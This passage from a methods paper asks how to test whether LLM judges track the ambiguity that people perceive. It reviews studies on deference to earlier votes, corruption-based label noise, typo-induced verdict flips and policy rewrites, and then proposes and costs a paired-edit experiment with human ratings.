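A larger shift on contested items would be weak evidence of understanding, because uncertain answers are easier to move. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, after a series of other questions answered mostly "yes" or mostly "no". Although the earlier answers concerned different items, they influenced the models about twice as much on items where the model had been uncertain without them (a standardized effect of 0.36, against 0.15 for the rest).

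Some of that difference may be arithmetic. Reducing the log-odds by 1 lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.27, but lowers one of 0.95 only to 0.87. An experimenter should therefore compare shifts in log-odds, and add a condition in which the prompt says the votes belong to a different item. If contested items shift just as much in that condition, the judge is merely easy to sway.

This control measures how much votes override the text. An experimenter can test whether a judge can tell clear items from contested ones using only the answers it gives when it isn't shown votes.

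### Making the item harder

Changing the item avoids the problem of deference because the judge never sees a vote. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* uses a program to add a corruption such as frost or blur to an image, usually at one of three strengths. A pool of classifiers then labels the corrupted image, and their averaged probabilities become its label spread. The resulting label noise depends on the item, and the experimenter knows what causes it and can adjust that cause.

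The benchmark also has an equivalent of consensus items, a "clean-start" option that keeps only the items every classifier labels correctly before the corruption. With light frost on CIFAR-10, 10.1% of labels were wrong across all images, but only 2.8% on the clean-start ones. At least seven of those ten percentage points therefore came from images that at least one classifier had already mislabeled. Without this filter, an experimenter would blame the frost for errors that existed before it was added.

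With light frost, the benchmark's label spreads were fairly close to the human ones in CIFAR10-H (a total variation distance of 0.133). But people had labeled the original images, not the frosted ones, so this doesn't show that frost affects people and classifiers alike. Under heavy noise, the classifiers often labeled very different images "frog", while people might have found those images unreadable.

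Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, collected human ratings of both versions of an item. The first sentence of each SNLI pair is a photo caption, so they could replace it with the photo. They took 225 pairs originally labeled "neutral" and had the same five people judge whether the second sentence followed from the caption and, later, from the photo. A photo contains details that the caption leaves out, so one might expect people to disagree less when they see the photo.

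| Change from caption to photo | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Less disagreement | 63 |
| More disagreement | 85 |
| Same amount of disagreement, different labels | 22 |
| Unanimous both times, but for a different label | 27 |
| Same label spread | 28 |

The average entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. The assumption that photos make items clearer would have been wrong for more pairs than it was right for. Among the pairs whose disagreement had changed, annotators kept their label but gave a different reason in 157 of 850 cases, a change that the spread of labels doesn't capture.

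The study did not have annotators repeat the caption version, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens cite a rate for other language tasks at which people change a quarter of their answers on a simple repeat. At that rate, at least one of five annotators would change their label on 76% of pairs (1 − 0.75⁵). Annotators who also had to explain each answer may change fewer, but only a repeat of the caption version could show how much of the change came from the photos.

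Thirteen vision-language models judged the same pairs, and 11 were more uncertain about the photos than the captions, even though people didn't clearly disagree more about the photos. The models' uncertainty was only weakly related to people's, with a median rank correlation of 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photos. If a judge becomes more uncertain after an edit, that is therefore poor evidence that the edit made the item more ambiguous to people.

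### Unstable judges, unchanged meaning

Some edits change a judge's answer without giving the item a second possible meaning. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested this with 3,822 model-written answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named workers lacked stamina. A judge decided whether each answer pointed to the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then added typos, informal spellings and missing punctuation, and counted how often the judge's decision changed. The table shows the results at the noise level they consider closest to real user text.

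| Judge | Flips, missing punctuation | Flips, all three kinds of noise | Typos: from "neither" to a person | Typos: from a person to "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.7% | 1.8% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 6.3% | 112 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 12.3% | 240 | 2 |

The program didn't add, remove or reorder any content words, and misspelling "stamina" doesn't give a sentence about stamina a second meaning. But Ryu and colleagues didn't test the noisy passages on people, so some may have become hard to read. The three open models had no randomness in their settings, so the noise must have caused their flips. GPT-5.4's 2% may include normal variation between runs.

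The direction of the flips also matters. Real ambiguity should make "neither" more common, but typos made the weaker judges choose a person more often. An experimenter who counted flips would conclude that these judges had become less certain, while one who counted "neither" answers would conclude that they had become more certain.

Adding an image can also change a judge's labels. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges label how literally or figuratively a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was used in each of 200 sentences. They then added an image showing either the sense used in the sentence or the opposite one, and told the judges to ignore it. The matching image changed 20.5% of the labels and the misleading one 19.4%. As a control, they kept the image but deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6% of the labels.

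When the two images led to different labels, only 37% of those labels moved toward the sense in the misleading image, so the judges weren't simply accepting the meaning in the picture. Agreement with the human majority barely changed, at 54.4% with no image, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. The new errors and the new correct answers canceled out, so measuring only overall agreement would have missed the images' effect.

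It is unclear whether the images affected people's labels too. Omar and colleagues used two groups of three annotators, and each group saw 50 sentences with matching images and 50 with misleading ones. Agreement was the same for both kinds of image in one group and eight percentage points lower with misleading images in the other, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers state that with 50 items per condition they could detect only differences of about 0.15 or more in per-item agreement, or 0.20 in kappa. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so detecting a difference of 0.05 in agreement would take about nine times as many, or 450 per condition. No annotator labeled the same sentence twice, so there is no human change rate to compare with the judges' 20%.

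### Changing the criteria

An experimenter can also keep the item the same and rewrite the instructions for judging it. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges records of AI agents' actions and a safety policy, then rewrote the policy. Some rewrites kept its meaning, which three annotators had to confirm, while others made it more lenient. The lenient policies changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges were responding to the policy's content.

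A judge's verdict should stay the same when a rewrite keeps the meaning, but GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts flipped 7% to 9% of the time. Rerunning the identical prompt flipped 6.8% of them, so the rewrites themselves had little effect. Without that baseline, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of the four main judges.

Weng and colleagues also report that 18% to 43% of all flips occurred on clear cases after rewrites that kept the policy's meaning. Some of these flips seem to reflect ordinary variation between runs. For GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model they added later, rewriting the policy caused no more flips than rerunning the prompt, yet 31% of its flips occurred on clear cases after such rewrites.

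Clearer criteria can make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split the scoring guidelines of three benchmarks into separate clauses and had five judges apply them. A language model then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and, as a control, the same number of other clauses.

On SummEval, rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement between the judges (alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the other clauses left it nearly unchanged at 0.572. The judges' agreement with the expert ratings didn't detectably change (difference in rank correlation −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two benchmarks, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers set in advance.

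Han and Kim suggest that when the model rewrites an ambiguous clause, it may choose a reading that the experts didn't have in mind. But the experts rated the summaries using the original guidelines, and the study collected no new ratings with the clearer ones. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified their coding rules, they agreed with each other much more often. People using Han and Kim's rewritten clauses might also have changed their ratings, perhaps in the same direction as the judges.

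### A paired-edit design

A sound test needs an edit that opens a second reading, a similar edit that doesn't, and human ratings of every version. Take a pair of sentences in which raters judge whether the second follows from the first:

- **Original:** "Anna phoned Peter after she got home."
- **Ambiguous edit:** "Anna phoned Maria after she got home."
- **Control edit:** "Anna phoned David after she got home."

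The second sentence is always "Anna got home before the phone call." In the original and the control, "she" can only naturally mean Anna. In the ambiguous edit, it could also mean Maria, and then we can't tell from the text when Anna got home. Both edits replace one name with another.

Unclear reference is a promising source of such edits. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that ChaosNLI raters chose "neutral" more often when it was unclear whether the two sentences referred to the same thing. The control edits could follow *MERGE* (2025), which replaces single words in sentence pairs, then has raters score whether the result is fluent and whether the original label still holds.

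The experiment then has four steps:

1. Use one group of people to confirm that the original is clear, and different people for all later ratings. This avoids the selection effect.
2. Randomly assign each new rater to one version of the item, because someone who has seen "Peter" may carry that reading over to "Maria". Let raters mark every answer they find reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend.
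3. Have the judge state what percentage of people would choose each answer. Use a fresh conversation for each version, as Temkit advises, and run the original twice to measure ordinary variation.
4. Compare the judge's change with the human change.

Let h be the share of people who choose "true" and q the judge's prediction of that share. The effects of opening the second reading are

human effect = h(ambiguous) − h(control)

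judge effect = q(ambiguous) − q(control).

The original drops out of both formulas, but the experimenter still needs it to check that the item started out clear and that the control edit did no harm. Here are invented results for three judges.

| Share answering "true" | People | Judge that follows the meaning | Judge that reacts to any edit | Judge that always hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 95% | 95% | 60% |
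| Control edit | 96% | 94% | 75% | 60% |
| Ambiguous edit | 66% | 70% | 74% | 60% |
| **Ambiguous minus control** | **−30** | **−24** | **−1** | **0** |

The second judge's prediction fell by 21 points when "Maria" replaced "Peter", but it fell by almost as much after the control edit, a harmless change of name. Without the control, the judge would have seemed sensitive to ambiguity. The third judge gains nothing from hedging, although its prediction of 60% is close to the human share on the ambiguous version.

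A fall in h doesn't prove that people are divided. In Riedler and colleagues' study, 27 pairs went from one unanimous label to another, which changes the shares completely without creating any disagreement. So the experimenter should also check that entropy has risen.

One item can't establish much, so the experimenter would repeat this with many sets of three and calculate the correlation between the human and judge effects. The analysis should include the sets where the ambiguous edit didn't divide people, since a good judge shouldn't change its prediction much on those either. Dropping them after seeing the ratings would bring back the selection effect.

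### Costs of the design

The human ratings are affordable. Using 200 sets of three versions, with 20 raters per version, requires 12,000 ratings. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), volunteers labeled newly written sentence pairs in a median of 21 seconds each and could flag ambiguous ones. At that speed, 12,000 ratings would take 70 hours and cost about $2,800 at the $40 or so an hour that Temkit paid annotators. The actual cost would be higher, because some answers take much longer than the median, marking every reasonable answer takes extra time, and the first step needs its own raters.

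Smaller panels would save money but make the comparison less precise. With 20 raters per version and shares like those in the table, the human effect for a single set has a standard error of about 11 points. If the true effects vary between sets with a standard deviation of 20 points, even a perfect judge's correlation with the measured human effects would reach only about 0.87. With five raters per version, it would reach only about 0.66.

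Running the judges costs very little by comparison. Han and Kim paid $237 for 129,770 requests. Testing ten judges on all three versions, plus one repeat of the original, would take 8,000 requests and cost about $15 at the same average price.

Writing the edits may cost as much as rating them. If a skilled writer needs 15 minutes to write and check both edits for one item, 200 items take 50 hours, or $2,000 at Temkit's rate. Some edits will fail, and the experimenter won't know which until the ratings arrive.

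The design also covers only some kinds of disagreement. A one-word change can make a pronoun unclear, but it can't easily turn a clear item into one that divides people over values. Changing the target of a joke from a football team to a religion might split raters, but it also changes the subject, so no control edit would match it. To test disagreement caused by vague criteria, the experimenter would have to edit the instructions instead of the item and collect new human ratings under each wording.
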